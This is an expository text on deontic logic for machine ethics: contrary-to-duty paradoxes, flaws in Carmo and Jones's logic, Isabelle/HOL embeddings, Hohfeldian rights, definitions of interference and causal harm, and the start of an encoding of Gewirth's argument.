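Benzmüller and colleagues rewrote the three norms as conditional obligations in system E. This time Nitpick found a model, the provers ran out of time without deriving a contradiction, and Nitpick found a countermodel to the statement that somebody ought to kill Mary. Three worlds, from best to worst, are enough for such a countermodel:

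1. The company processes the data lawfully and keeps them, and nobody kills Mary.
2. The company processes the data unlawfully and erases them, and nobody kills Mary.
3. The company processes the data unlawfully and keeps them, and somebody kills Mary.

The best world is lawful. In the best lawful world, the company keeps the data, and in the best unlawful world, it erases them. All three norms are therefore true, but nobody kills Mary in the best world, so there is no obligation to kill her. Making it wrong to kill her would require a separate norm.

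System E is less helpful about what the company should do now. Even in world 2, the unconditional obligation to erase the data is false, because the company keeps them in the best world. To get the right advice, users have to include the unlawful processing in the condition. They also have to leave out facts that the company can still change, because $O(A|A)$ is an axiom. If the condition includes keeping the unlawful data, system E implies that the company ought to keep them.

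### Carmo and Jones's logic

From 1997 onwards, José Carmo and Andrew Jones developed a logic that represents which facts people can still change. They wanted it to keep contrary-to-duty sentences consistent and independent, and to imply both what ought to have happened and what ought to happen now. The encoding of Gewirth's argument uses a version of this logic.

Each world $w$ has two sets of alternatives. The open alternatives, $av(w)$, are the worlds that can still come about. The possible alternatives, $pv(w)$, also include worlds that could have come about but no longer can. Every world has at least one open alternative, every open alternative is also a possible one, and every world is a possible alternative to itself.

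The logic treats a statement as the set of worlds where it is true. A function $ob$ takes a set of worlds $X$, called the context, and returns the sets that are obligatory in that context. The table gives the five conditions on $ob$ as they appear in *Theory CJDDLplus*, the Isabelle file for Gewirth's argument.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 5a | $\emptyset \notin ob(X)$ | A contradiction is never obligatory. |
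| 5b | If $Y \cap X = Z \cap X$, then $Y \in ob(X)$ if and only if $Z \in ob(X)$. | Only the worlds in the context matter. |
| 5c | $Y \cap Z \in ob(X)$ whenever $X \cap Y \cap Z \neq \emptyset$ and $Y, Z \in ob(X)$. | If two things are obligatory and compatible, doing both is obligatory. |
| 5d | If $Y \subseteq X \subseteq Z$ and $Y \in ob(X)$, then $(Z \setminus X) \cup Y \in ob(Z)$. | If $Y$ is obligatory given $X$, then "if $X$, then $Y$" is obligatory in any wider context. |
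| 5e | $Z \in ob(Y)$ whenever $Z \in ob(X)$, $Y \subseteq X$ and $Y \cap Z \neq \emptyset$. | An obligation remains in any narrower context where it is still possible to fulfil it. |

There are three kinds of obligation:

- Conditional: $O(B|A)$ is true if $B \in ob(A)$.
- Actual: $O_a B$ is true at $w$ if $B \in ob(av(w))$ and $B$ is false in some open alternative.
- Ideal: $O_i B$ is true at $w$ if $B \in ob(pv(w))$ and $B$ is false in some possible alternative.

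The requirement that $B$ be false somewhere means that nobody has an actual or ideal obligation to do what is unavoidable.

For example, suppose Ann can return Ben's book by hand ($h$), return it by post ($p$) or keep it ($k$), and only keeping it is forbidden. We can let $Y$ be obligatory in $X$ if $Y$ contains at least one world of $X$ and every world of $X$ except possibly $k$. This function satisfies all five conditions. All three worlds remain possible alternatives, but the open ones change when the post office closes for the weekend and again when Ann moves abroad with the book.

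| | At first | Post office closed | Ann has moved abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open alternatives | $h, p, k$ | $h, k$ | $k$ |
| Actual obligation to return the book | yes | yes | no |
| Actual obligation to return it by hand | no | yes | no |
| Ideal obligation to return the book | yes | yes | yes |

At first, $\{h\}$ is not obligatory because it leaves out $p$. When the post office closes, the context shrinks to $\{h, k\}$ and $\{h\}$ becomes obligatory. Once Ann has moved abroad, she can no longer return the book, so the actual obligation disappears, but the ideal one remains. Carmo and Jones define a violation as an ideal obligation whose content is false, and by that definition Ann has violated her duty.

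### Ought implies can

Conditions 5a and 5b imply that whatever is obligatory given $X$ is compatible with $X$. Suppose $Y \in ob(X)$ and $Y \cap X = \emptyset$. Then $Y$ and $\emptyset$ have the same intersection with $X$, so $\emptyset \in ob(X)$ by 5b, which contradicts 5a.

For actual obligations, this is a version of the principle that ought implies can: if something ought to happen, it happens in at least one open alternative. Standard deontic logic only guarantees that it happens in an ideal alternative, which may not be open. System E guarantees even less, because if every world where $A$ is true has a better one where $A$ is also true, no world is best among them, and every statement counts as obligatory given $A$, even a contradiction. An author can exclude such cases with further postulates about betterness.

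In the principle that "ought" implies "can", "can" means that the outcome is possible, not that somebody is able to bring it about. If an encoding treats a world in which Ann lifts a piano as possible, the logic allows her to have a duty to lift one, even if she isn't able to. Some people also reject the principle, for example because they think a debtor who has spent the money still ought to repay it. In Carmo and Jones's logic, they could describe that as an ideal obligation.

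### Obligations that spread

Conditions 5d and 5e imply that if something is obligatory in a context, everything it entails there is obligatory too. That is, if $Y \in ob(X)$ and $Y \subseteq Z \subseteq X$, then $Z \in ob(X)$.

1. Remove from $X$ the worlds that are in $Z$ but not in $Y$, which leaves $X' = Y \cup (X \setminus Z)$.
2. $Y$ is not empty, by 5a, and it lies inside $X'$. So $Y \in ob(X')$, by 5e.
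3. Now widen the context from $X'$ back to $X$. By 5d, the removed worlds together with $Y$ are obligatory in $X$, and these make up $Z$.

So Ross's paradox returns, since a duty to post the letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. With condition 5e this has a much worse consequence. Suppose Ann could also burn Ben's book:

1. Ann ought to return the book.
2. So she ought to return it or burn it.
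3. Consider only the worlds where she doesn't return it. It is still possible there to "return it or burn it", so by 5e this is still obligatory.
4. In those worlds, "return it or burn it" amounts to burning it. By 5b, given that Ann doesn't return the book, she ought to burn it.

The same argument works for keeping the book, or for anything else she could do without returning it. *A conflict between some semantic conditions of Carmo and Jones* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2020) gives this argument in general form and calls the conclusion "patently absurd".

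Chisholm's sentences are consistent in this logic, but the conclusion also makes the third follow from the first. As long as the man could stay at home and say nothing, his duty to go implies that he ought to say nothing if he stays at home. This breaks Carmo and Jones's own requirement that the sentences be independent.

*First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning* (Benzmüller and Parent, 2018) ran an earlier version of the data protection test in standard deontic logic and derived an obligation to kill the boss. When Benzmüller and Parent switched to Carmo and Jones's logic with the same norms, Nitpick found a countermodel to that obligation, and they described the logic as robust against contrary-to-duty cases. But they tested only unconditional obligations. Given that the company has processed the data unlawfully, the logic implies that somebody ought to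 kill the boss, if this is possible. If the unlawful processing holds in every open alternative, and the boss is killed in some of them but not all, killing the boss becomes an actual obligation.

Carmo and Jones's 1997 version had a stronger form of 5c, which didn't require the two obligations to be compatible. Ann's duties to burn the book and to keep it would then combine into a duty to do the impossible, which 5a forbids. So there can't be two worlds in which she fails to return it. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen 2026) proves in Lean that the 1997 conditions have only three kinds of model: those where nothing is obligatory, those where only what is unavoidable is obligatory, and those where a single world is forbidden, as with Ann's book. This makes the system too weak for any theory in which people can do wrong in more than one way.

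Even the weaker 5c gives unacceptable results when obligations conflict. In an example from Kjos-Hanssen, Alice and Beatrice have both accepted marriage proposals from James. Suppose he ought to marry Alice and ought to marry Beatrice, but can't marry both. Then he ought to marry Alice or Deirdre, whom he despises, and he ought to marry Beatrice or Deirdre. Marrying Deirdre would satisfy both of these obligations, so by 5c he ought to marry her. Any theory that allows real dilemmas should therefore avoid these conditions.

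Carmo and Jones revised the logic again in 2022, but Kjos-Hanssen derives a milder fault from 5b, 5e and a further condition, 5f. Under 5f, anything obligatory in two contexts is obligatory in their union. Suppose a student who can get only an A or a B ought to get an A, and a student who can get only a C or a D ought to get a C. By 5b, the student in each context ought to get "an A or a C", so by 5f the same holds when all four grades are possible. By 5e it still holds after an A becomes impossible, so a student who can get a B, C or D ought to get a C.

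In the 2020 paper, Kjos-Hanssen suggests a repair that uses a function to pick out the ideal worlds in each context. A statement is obligatory if it is true in all of them. When the context narrows, any ideal worlds that remain are still the ideal ones, but if none remain, the standard can change. Ann returns Ben's book in every ideal world, so once she can't return it, a new standard applies, and it doesn't follow that she must burn it. This is close to system E. An author could combine such a function with Carmo and Jones's open and possible alternatives, which don't cause the problem.

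### Embedding a logic in Isabelle/HOL

Isabelle/HOL has no built-in operator for "ought". An author can define one by writing its truth conditions in higher-order logic, which is called a shallow semantic embedding. Here is actual obligation, slightly simplified from the published code:

```
typedecl w
type_synonym σ = "w ⇒ bool"

consts
  av :: "w ⇒ σ"
  ob :: "σ ⇒ σ ⇒ bool"

definition Oa :: "σ ⇒ σ" where
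  "Oa B ≡ λx. ob (av x) B ∧ (∃v. av x v ∧ ¬ B v)"
```

Worlds have type `w`, and statements have type `σ`, the type of functions from worlds to truth values. `λx. …` is the function that takes a world `x` and returns the truth value of what follows the dot. So `Oa B` is true at `x` if `B` is obligatory among the open alternatives of `x` and `B` is false in at least one of them. The conditions on `av` and `ob` are stated in an `axiomatization`. A formula of the deontic logic is valid if it is true at every world, and Isabelle's existing provers and model finders can work on it.

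A deep embedding instead defines the formulas of the deontic logic as a data type and adds rules for evaluating them. This makes it easier to prove things about the logic as a whole but harder to automate proofs within it. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) compares the two approaches for a simple modal logic and gives some evidence that a minimal shallow embedding works better for certain reasoning tasks.

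An embedding is faithful if exactly the same formulas are valid in the original logic and in the embedding. In *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018) prove that their embedding of Carmo and Jones's logic is faithful. They turn each model of the logic into a model of the axioms in higher-order logic, and vice versa, then show by induction on the length of a formula that it has the same truth value in both. A formula therefore has a countermodel in the original logic exactly when it has one in the embedding.

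This rules out a distorted embedding as the explanation for a strange theorem, but it can't show that the logic suits the ethical theory. A faithful embedding of Carmo and Jones's conditions also reproduces the duty to burn the book. Some routine checks would miss this fault too. In *Theory CJDDLplus*, Nitpick finds a model of the conditions and a countermodel to the statement that whatever is true is obligatory. Both results are correct, but neither involves a violated duty.

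### LogiKEy's three layers

LogiKEy, the framework that Benzmüller and colleagues propose for this kind of work, separates an encoding into three layers:

- L1 contains the logic, such as system E, or a combination of logics.
- L2 contains the ethical or legal theory, such as the data protection norms.
- L3 contains the applications, such as a component that checks an AI system's proposed actions.

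Each layer imports the one below it, but a failure in a higher layer can be a reason to change a lower one. For example, tests of the norms at L2 revealed an obligation to kill Mary, and the remedy was a different logic at L1. An encoding can also start at any layer. The work on Gewirth's argument began at L2 and required a new combination of logics at L1.

Keeping the layers apart makes it easy to try the same theory with several logics, though the theory may need some rewriting. Benzmüller and Parent changed only the line that imports the logic, but the later test with system E also required conditional versions of the norms. If a result changes, the author then has to check whether the logic or the new wording caused it.

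### Norms, exceptions and agents

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* sorts the proposed solutions by what they change, such as the "ought" operator, the "if", or the treatment of time or agents. Accounting for time helps with Chisholm's man, who ought to go until it is too late and, after that, ought not to say that he is coming. It helps less with a rule that nobody ought to have a dog but anyone who has one ought to put up a warning sign, because the two duties can apply at the same time.

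Input/output logic treats a norm as a pair $(a, b)$, meaning "if $a$, then $b$", rather than as a statement that is true or false. A procedure takes the facts as input and returns the obligations as output. This suits people who think that a command such as "close the door" has no truth value. But shallow embeddings rely on truth conditions, which input/output logic doesn't have. When Benzmüller and colleagues surveyed the field in 2020, the only attempts to embed input/output logic were first experiments with two of its versions.

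Defeasible logics allow rules to have exceptions, so a conclusion holds unless something overrides it. This matters for law and for ethical theories with several basic duties. Suppose somebody who has promised to meet a friend ought to do so. By 5e, they still ought to if they pass a drowning child on the way, as long as they can still make the meeting. Carmo and Jones's logic therefore can't represent a duty to meet the friend that gives way in an emergency. System E can, because the best worlds where they have made the promise may not include any with a drowning child. Among the worlds with both the promise and a drowning child, the best may be ones where they miss the meeting.

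Logics of agency add an operator for "the agent sees to it that". This makes them attractive for theories of rights, because the operators in the other logics specify what ought to be the case but not who ought to bring it about. For example, "It ought to be that Ben does not interfere with Ann" could mean that Ben has a duty to leave her alone, or that somebody else has a duty to stop him. However, some logics of agency are hard to automate. One version that includes time has only infinite models, so Isabelle's model finders, which search finite ones, are of no use for it.

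## Writing definitions of rights and interference

A theory might state one of Ann's rights as "Ben ought not to interfere with Ann". A logic of obligation can express the "ought", but it can't express that Ben owes this to Ann, and it doesn't define interference. An author who encodes the theory has to write definitions or postulates for owing a duty to someone and for interference.

### Hohfeld's positions

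In 1913 the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things. He separated four kinds of right and paired each with a position that somebody else holds. In the table's examples, Ann owns a field and Ben lives next to it.

| Ann's position | Ben's position |
|---|---|
| Claim: Ann has a claim against Ben that he stay off the field. | Duty: Ben has a duty to Ann to stay off the field. |
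| Privilege: Ann has no duty to Ben to stay off the field herself. | No-claim: Ben has no claim against Ann that she stay off it. |
| Power: Ann can change Ben's duties, for example by letting him cross the field. | Liability: Ann can change Ben's duties. |
| Immunity: Ben can't end Ann's ownership by selling the field. | Disability: Ben has no power to sell the field. |

Hohfeld called the two positions in each row correlatives, because neither exists without the other. Sergot, in *Normative Positions*, writes the first row as an equivalence:

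$$\text{Claim}(x, y, F) \leftrightarrow \text{Duty}(y, x, F)$$

Under correlativity, $x$ has a claim against $y$ that $F$ if and only if $y$ has a duty to $x$ that $F$. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) uses the same formula for the claim and the duty. An encoder can do the same by making "claim" an abbreviation for the corresponding duty. Correlativity is then true by definition, so it can't be used to test the encoding.

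Some philosophers dispute that claims and duties always come in pairs. *Rights, Abstraction, and Correlativity* (Jonker, 2017) discusses counterexamples by Joseph Raz and Neil MacCormick. For instance, an orphan arguably has a right to care before anyone has worked out who must provide it. Jonker replies that claims and duties can both be more or less specific, so an unspecified claim can correspond to an equally unspecified duty. The equivalence above can't express this, because it requires a particular person $y$ who has the duty.

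Privileges are easy to mistranslate. Ann has a privilege of doing something if she has no duty to do the opposite:

$$\text{Privilege}(x, y, F) \leftrightarrow \neg\,\text{Duty}(x, y, \neg F)$$

Without the second negation, Ann's privilege of crossing her field becomes the absence of a duty to cross it. The definition also has to mention $y$, because a person can have a privilege as regards one person but not another. Markovich (2019), in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*, quotes Hohfeld's example of a man who owns a salad and has promised one person never to eat it. He has no privilege of eating it as regards that person, but he has one as regards everybody else.

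*Understanding Privacy by Formalizing It* (2026) treats a privilege as a directed form of weak permission, which is the absence of a prohibition. A privilege therefore doesn't protect its holder. For example, Ann's privilege of crossing the field doesn't settle whether Ben may park a tractor in her way.

Powers differ from permissions. Someone who acts without permission can expect a sanction, but an attempt to act without the necessary power fails. If Ben has no power to sell Ann's field, no sale takes place even if he signs a contract to sell it. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) describes eFLINT, a language for writing norms that distinguishes powers from permissions. It pairs each duty with a claimant and each power with someone it affects.

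### How Kanger and Lindahl counted the types of right

Stig Kanger and later Lars Lindahl tried to replace Hohfeld's informal list with an exhaustive one. They combined "ought" with an operator for action, where $E_a F$ means that $a$ brings it about that $F$. The only assumptions about this operator are that $F$ is true if somebody brings it about, and that logically equivalent statements are interchangeable. Their logic of "ought" is in effect standard deontic logic, whose faults Sergot considers "relatively benign" for this purpose.

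Let $F$ mean that there is a fence between Ann's land and Ben's. Kanger's method has three steps:

1. Write down the four simplest statements about Ann's obligations: $O E_a F$, $O \neg E_a F$, $O E_a \neg F$ and $O \neg E_a \neg F$.
2. Combine their truth values in every possible way, which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations.
3. Delete the inconsistent ones, which leaves six.

Exactly one of the six types is true in any situation. For two people there are $6 \times 6 = 36$ combinations. Ten of these are inconsistent, because one person has to bring about a result while the other may bring about the opposite. This leaves 26 types of right between two people in Kanger's theory.

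Lindahl started from acts instead. Ann can bring about a fence, bring it about that there is no fence, or do neither. She may do at least one of these, since standard deontic logic doesn't allow everything to be forbidden. That leaves $2^3 - 1 = 7$ types:

| May Ann bring about a fence? | May she bring it about that there is none? | May she do neither? | Her position |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | She may do as she likes. |
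| yes | yes | no | She must settle the matter one way or the other. |
| yes | no | yes | She may put up a fence but not prevent one. |
| no | yes | yes | She may prevent a fence but not put one up. |
| yes | no | no | She must put up a fence. |
| no | yes | no | She must prevent a fence. |
| no | no | yes | She must stay out of it. |

Kanger's method doesn't distinguish the first two rows. Sergot's example of the second row is a judge who may have a prisoner locked up or see to it that the prisoner isn't locked up, but may not leave the question undecided.

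For two people, Lindahl's method gives $7 \times 7 = 49$ combinations, of which 35 are consistent. These describe each person separately, so they miss duties that people have together. For example, it might be obligatory that Ann or Ben puts up a fence, although neither individually has to. Lindahl therefore also considered pairs of acts. There are nine pairs, but two are impossible because one neighbour brings about a fence while the other brings it about that there is none. The permitted pairs can be any non-empty set of the other seven, which gives $2^7 - 1 = 127$ types.

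Sergot splits the case where Ann does neither into two, depending on whether there is a fence, which gives four possibilities instead of three.

| | One person | Two people, described separately | Two people, described jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanger | 6 | 26 | – |
| Lindahl | 7 | 35 | 127 |
| Sergot | 15 | – | 255 |

Sergot's general formula for the number of types with $m$ people and $n$ states of affairs is $2^{2^{(m+1)n}} - 1$. For two neighbours and two possible fences, this is more than $10^{19}$. Nobody can read a list of that length, so Sergot wrote a program that rules out types based on the answers to a series of questions. In one example, with two people, three cars and the rules of a car park, the formula gives $2^{512} - 1$ types, but about two dozen questions are enough to find the right one. The questions also reveal points the rules leave open, such as whether one person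 may park two cars at the same time.

An encoding only needs the distinctions that its ethical theory uses. Hohfeld believed that his concepts were the "lowest common denominators" of law, but Sergot concludes that there is no point in looking for such a set, because legal relations can always be described in more detail.

The formulas are also easy to misread. Lindahl describes a man, John, who may neither bring about nor prevent the painting of his neighbour's house, since it is none of his business. If John may help his neighbour paint it, then the two may bring it about together, and in this logic it follows that John may bring it about. So the formula meant to keep John out of his neighbour's affairs also forbids him to help.

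### Duties to somebody

Suppose Ben has promised Ann that he will feed Carl's cat. An encoder could write his duty as $O E_b F$, where $F$ means that somebody has fed the cat. The formula would be the same if Ben had promised Carl instead, or nobody, so it doesn't determine who may release Ben from the duty or whom he wrongs if he forgets. Henning Herrestad and Christen Krogh called this "loss of direction". The encoding of Gewirth's argument has the same problem, since its obligation operator doesn't specify who has the right.

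Adding names to the operator, as in $O_{b \to a}$, restores the direction but doesn't explain it. One explanation is that Ben owes the duty to whoever benefits from it, and another is that he owes it to whoever can demand that he fulfil it. These can be different people. Carl gets most of the benefit if Ben feeds the cat, but Ann is the one who can hold Ben to his promise. Sergot thinks both concepts are useful and neither is easy to formalise.

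David Makinson suggested that Ben has a duty to Ann to do something if she would have the power to take legal action against him for not doing it. Sergot objects that people can sue even when nobody has a duty to them, though they will probably lose. Markovich avoids this by referring to what the courts owe Ann. On this analysis, Ben has a duty to Ann to do something if and only if, necessarily, whenever he doesn't do it, she has a claim against the courts that they make him compensate for it. Without "necessarily", the conditional would be true whenever Ben did something, so he would have a duty to Ann to do everything he does.

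Ann's claim against the courts is itself a claim, so the same analysis requires a second court to enforce it, a third to enforce her claim against the second, and so on. Markovich stops the regress by exempting the courts, or by ending it at the highest court of appeal. The analysis also covers only legal rights. For moral rights, Makinson says instead that Ann is "entitled to complain", but then the encoder has to explain this entitlement.

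Lindahl's proposal is easier to use in ethics. It takes "$x$ wrongs $y$", written $W(x, y)$, as a primitive term and defines a duty to somebody as follows:

$$O_{x \to y} F := \Box(\neg F \rightarrow W(x, y))$$

So Ben has a duty to Ann to feed the cat if, necessarily, he wrongs her by not feeding it. In Isabelle, with `R` for the relation between a world and its alternatives, this becomes:

```
consts
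  R :: "w ⇒ σ"
  W :: "person ⇒ person ⇒ σ"

definition Duty :: "person ⇒ person ⇒ σ ⇒ σ" where
  "Duty x y F ≡ λw. ∀v. R w v ⟶ ¬ F v ⟶ W x y v"

definition Claim :: "person ⇒ person ⇒ σ ⇒ σ" where
  "Claim y x F ≡ Duty x y F"
```

Lindahl connects these duties to ordinary obligation with two postulates. The first is that whenever somebody wrongs somebody, something bad has happened, and the second is that it is possible for nothing bad to happen. Together they rule out conflicting duties, even to different people. James, who is engaged to both Alice and Beatrice, wrongs one of them whatever he does, so something bad is unavoidable, contrary to the second postulate. A theory that allows such conflicts can drop the first postulate, but then a duty to somebody no longer implies an ordinary obligation.

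### Rights against interference and rights to help

Claims can require other people to leave somebody alone or to do something for them. Markovich defines a civil liberty, such as free speech, as a claim against everyone else that nobody stop the holder. With Lindahl's operator, Ann's right against interference by Ben and her right to his help look like this:

- Non-interference: $O_{b \to a} \neg E_b \neg E_a F$. Ben has a duty to Ann not to bring it about that she doesn't bring about $F$.
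- Help: $O_{b \to a} E_b F$. Ben has a duty to Ann to bring about $F$.

Everyone can respect a right against interference at the same time, usually by doing nothing. A right to be helped raises the question of who has to act. If Ann is drowning and Ben and Carl are both on the bank, perhaps one of them ought to rescue her, although neither has to if the other does. Lindahl's 127 types include joint duties of this kind.

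A careless definition of interference can turn a right not to be interfered with into a right to be helped. Suppose an encoding makes "nobody interferes with Ann's breathing" equivalent to "Ann can breathe". The duty not to interfere then requires that she be able to breathe, so people violate it if she falls into a river and nobody pulls her out.

### Three definitions of interference

Let $F$ now mean that Ben goes for a walk. An encoder could define interference with the walk in at least three ways:

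- The walk is impossible. Somebody interferes if and only if Ben goes for a walk in none of the open alternatives. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use a postulate of this kind.
- Somebody prevents the walk. Ann interferes if she brings it about that Ben doesn't go, $E_a \neg F$.
- Somebody harms Ben. Ann interferes if she causes an outcome that is worse for him than some baseline.

"Prevents" has more than one meaning. In the fence example, Sergot distinguishes $E_b \neg F$, which means that Ben brings it about that there is no fence, from $E_b \neg E_a F$, which means that he brings it about that Ann doesn't put one up. If Ben rushes out and builds the fence first, he may prevent her only in the second sense.

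Whoever writes the definitions must also decide what "brings about" means, because Kanger and Lindahl's two principles leave it almost entirely open. On a but-for reading, Ann brings about whatever would not have happened without her act. In the "sees to it that" logics, roughly, she brings about a result only if her choice guarantees it whatever other people do.

### Harm as a causal concept

The simplest definition of harm is that an act harms somebody if they would have been better off without it. This definition implies that a heart attack doesn't harm Batman if it kills him a moment before a cannonball hits his body, because the cannonball would have killed him anyway. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) develops a more careful definition to handle such cases.

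Their solution uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how they affect each other. Let $H$ be the heart attack and $C$ the arrival of the cannonball. Batman's heart stops if he has a heart attack ($S = H$), the cannonball kills him if it arrives while his heart is beating ($K = C \wedge \neg S$), and he dies if either happens ($D = S \vee K$). To find out whether the heart attack caused his death:

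1. Hold fixed a fact about what actually happened, in this case that the cannonball didn't kill him ($K = 0$).
2. Remove the heart attack ($H = 0$).
3. Recalculate the rest. Batman's heart doesn't stop, so he survives, and the heart attack therefore caused his death.

Beckers and colleagues then add a default utility, a baseline for how well off the person should be. An act harms a person if there is an alternative act for which two conditions hold:

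- H1: The actual outcome is worse for the person than the default.
- H2: The act, rather than the alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The act *strictly* harms the person if the alternative would not have led to something even worse (H3).

The default separates harming people from failing to benefit them. If Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than he could have been. If the default is that Robin has no new clubs, H1 fails and Batman hasn't harmed him. But if Batman has bought his loyal caddy Robin new clubs every season, the default may be different, and Batman may have harmed him by keeping the clubs.

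### Objections to the causal definition

The definition doesn't include a rule for choosing the default. Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since people who disagree about harm can identify where they disagree. They justify the default for the golf clubs by pointing out that Robin isn't entitled to expect any. But a theory of rights would be circular if it defined rights in terms of interference, interference in terms of the default, and the default in terms of what people are entitled to. An encoder can avoid this by making the default a primitive term, but the postulates about it will then be moral premises.

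The verdict also depends on which alternatives the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its driver, Bob. If the model's only alternative is to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would then have avoided both crashes. Adding this option to the model makes the harm strict.

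In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) define harm relative to a default action instead of a default utility. They compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, while the second cures 80% and kills 20%. Each leaves 80% of patients alive, but the second kills some patients, 10% of the total, who would have survived without it. Beckers and colleagues object that under this definition the default action can never count as harmful, even if a doctor follows the usual guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction.

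Comparisons of this kind can also go round in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three options for tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects):

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the rest |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

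At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment benefits at least as many people as it harms could therefore end up with something worse than the starting point. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utility, which can't produce such a cycle. But by that measure, the two treatments in Richens and colleagues' example are equal, even though one of them kills people.

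### Testing the definitions

Five cases show how the definitions differ. In each, the theory gives people a right that nobody restrict, or try to restrict, their options without their consent.

- **Landslide:** A landslide blocks the only path from Ben's house. Nobody caused it and nobody can clear it.
- **Failed attempt:** Ann tries to lock Ben in, but the key snaps and he goes for his walk.
- **Threat:** Ann will burn Ben's books if he goes for a walk, so he reluctantly stays at home.
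- **Surgery:** A surgeon anaesthetises Ben for a successful operation that he needs and has agreed to. He would otherwise have gone for a walk.
- **Locked door:** Ann locks Ben in for the afternoon. He spends it reading, as he would have anyway, and never tries the door.

The table uses the but-for reading of "brings about" and counts only strict harm by people. The baseline is an ordinary afternoon without Ann's involvement, except in the surgery case, where it is Ben's condition without the operation. The last column combines the first two definitions, so Ann interferes if she brings it about that the walk is impossible, $E_a \neg \Diamond F$.

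| Case | Does anyone violate Ben's right? | Walk is impossible | Somebody prevents the walk | Somebody harms Ben | Somebody makes the walk impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landslide | no | yes (wrong) | no | no | no |
| Failed attempt | yes | no (wrong) | no (wrong) | no (wrong) | no (wrong) |
| Threat | yes | no (wrong) | yes | yes | no (wrong) |
| Surgery | no | yes (wrong) | yes (wrong) | no | yes (wrong) |
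| Locked door | yes | yes | no (wrong) | no (wrong) | yes |

The harm definition gets the most cases right, but it gets surgery right partly by luck. It has no condition about consent, so it would give the same result if the surgeon had operated successfully on Ben against his will. Its error in the locked door case is hard to fix. The encoder could count unused options as part of Ben's welfare, but would then have to decide how much each one is worth.

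The second definition's verdicts depend on how one reads "brings about". If Ann's choice has to guarantee the result, she prevents the walk by locking the door but not by making the threat, since Ben could still defy her. The two verdicts swap, and the definition still gets only two cases right.

The combined definition is easier to repair. It handles the landslide correctly because it requires somebody to have acted. It still implies that if the walk is possible, nobody has interfered with it, since whatever people bring about is true. It no longer implies that if nobody has interfered with the walk, the walk is possible, so a proof that relies on this converse will fail.

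Adding "without Ben's consent" to the definition fixes the surgery case, but it requires a new primitive term for consent and decisions about how consent works, such as whether Ben can consent under pressure or change his mind halfway through.

The definitions need a separate term for trying, because "brings about" implies success and so can't describe a failed attempt. Makinson pointed out that an unsuccessful attempt to interfere may already infringe somebody's rights. The simplest fix is to keep the definition of interference unchanged and add a second duty not to try to interfere. If attempts counted as interference, the fact that a walk is possible would no longer imply that nobody has interfered with it.

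Threats are harder to classify. If Ann threatens to deprive Ben of his books for going for a walk, he can still go, but she has removed the option of going and keeping his books. If the encoder applies the definition of interference to this combined option, the threat counts as interference, provided that Ann isn't bluffing. But a shopkeeper who charges for umbrellas also removes an option, having an umbrella and keeping the money. To distinguish the shopkeeper from Ann, the encoding needs a postulate that Ben is entitled to keep his books if he goes for a walk but isn't entitled to a free umbrella.

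## Encoding a whole theory: Gewirth's argument for rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that anyone who acts for a purpose must, to be consistent, accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. The resulting rule, which he called the Principle of Generic Consistency, requires people to respect these rights in themselves and in everyone their actions affect. The Isabelle encoding of his argument combines Carmo and Jones's logic with primitive terms, postulates, and a definition of a right in terms of interference.

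### The argument in six steps

The legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld, Gewirth's main defender, divided the argument into numbered steps in a 1991 book. The encoding follows six of them and keeps his numbers, so the table jumps from 5 to 13.

| Step | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1 | I act voluntarily for some purpose that I have chosen, so I am an agent. |
| 2 | This purpose is good, in the sense that I value it. |
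| 3 | I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all. |
| 4 | My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods, at least for me. |
| 5 | I have a claim right to freedom and well-being, even if nobody else does. |
| 13 | Every agent has a claim right to freedom and well-being. |

Benzmüller and colleagues label step 1 as the only premise and treat the others as derived, so nearly everything depends on what the words mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains them. "Good" means only "worth achieving" by the agent's own standards, so a burglar's purpose is good in this sense. Freedom is control over one's behaviour through informed and unforced choice. Well-being has three levels:

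- Basic well-being includes life, health and food.
- Nonsubtractive well-being is whatever keeps an agent's abilities from shrinking, such as not being a victim of theft or broken promises.
- Additive well-being is whatever expands those abilities, such as education and self-esteem.

Gewirth called his argument's method dialectically necessary. It is dialectical because it works out what an agent must accept from her own standpoint, and necessary because she must accept it simply as an agent, whatever her purposes are. The conclusion is therefore that every rational agent must *hold* that all agents have rights, which is weaker than saying that they have them. Beyleveld, in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld*, marks the difference with brackets. If $R$ means that Ben has the rights, then $\{R\}_{\text{Ann}}$ means that Ann must accept $R$ or else misunderstand what it is to be an agent.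 He contrasts this with "dialectically contingent" arguments, which start from something that only some people accept, such as that everybody deserves impartial treatment.

### From "necessary good" to "right"

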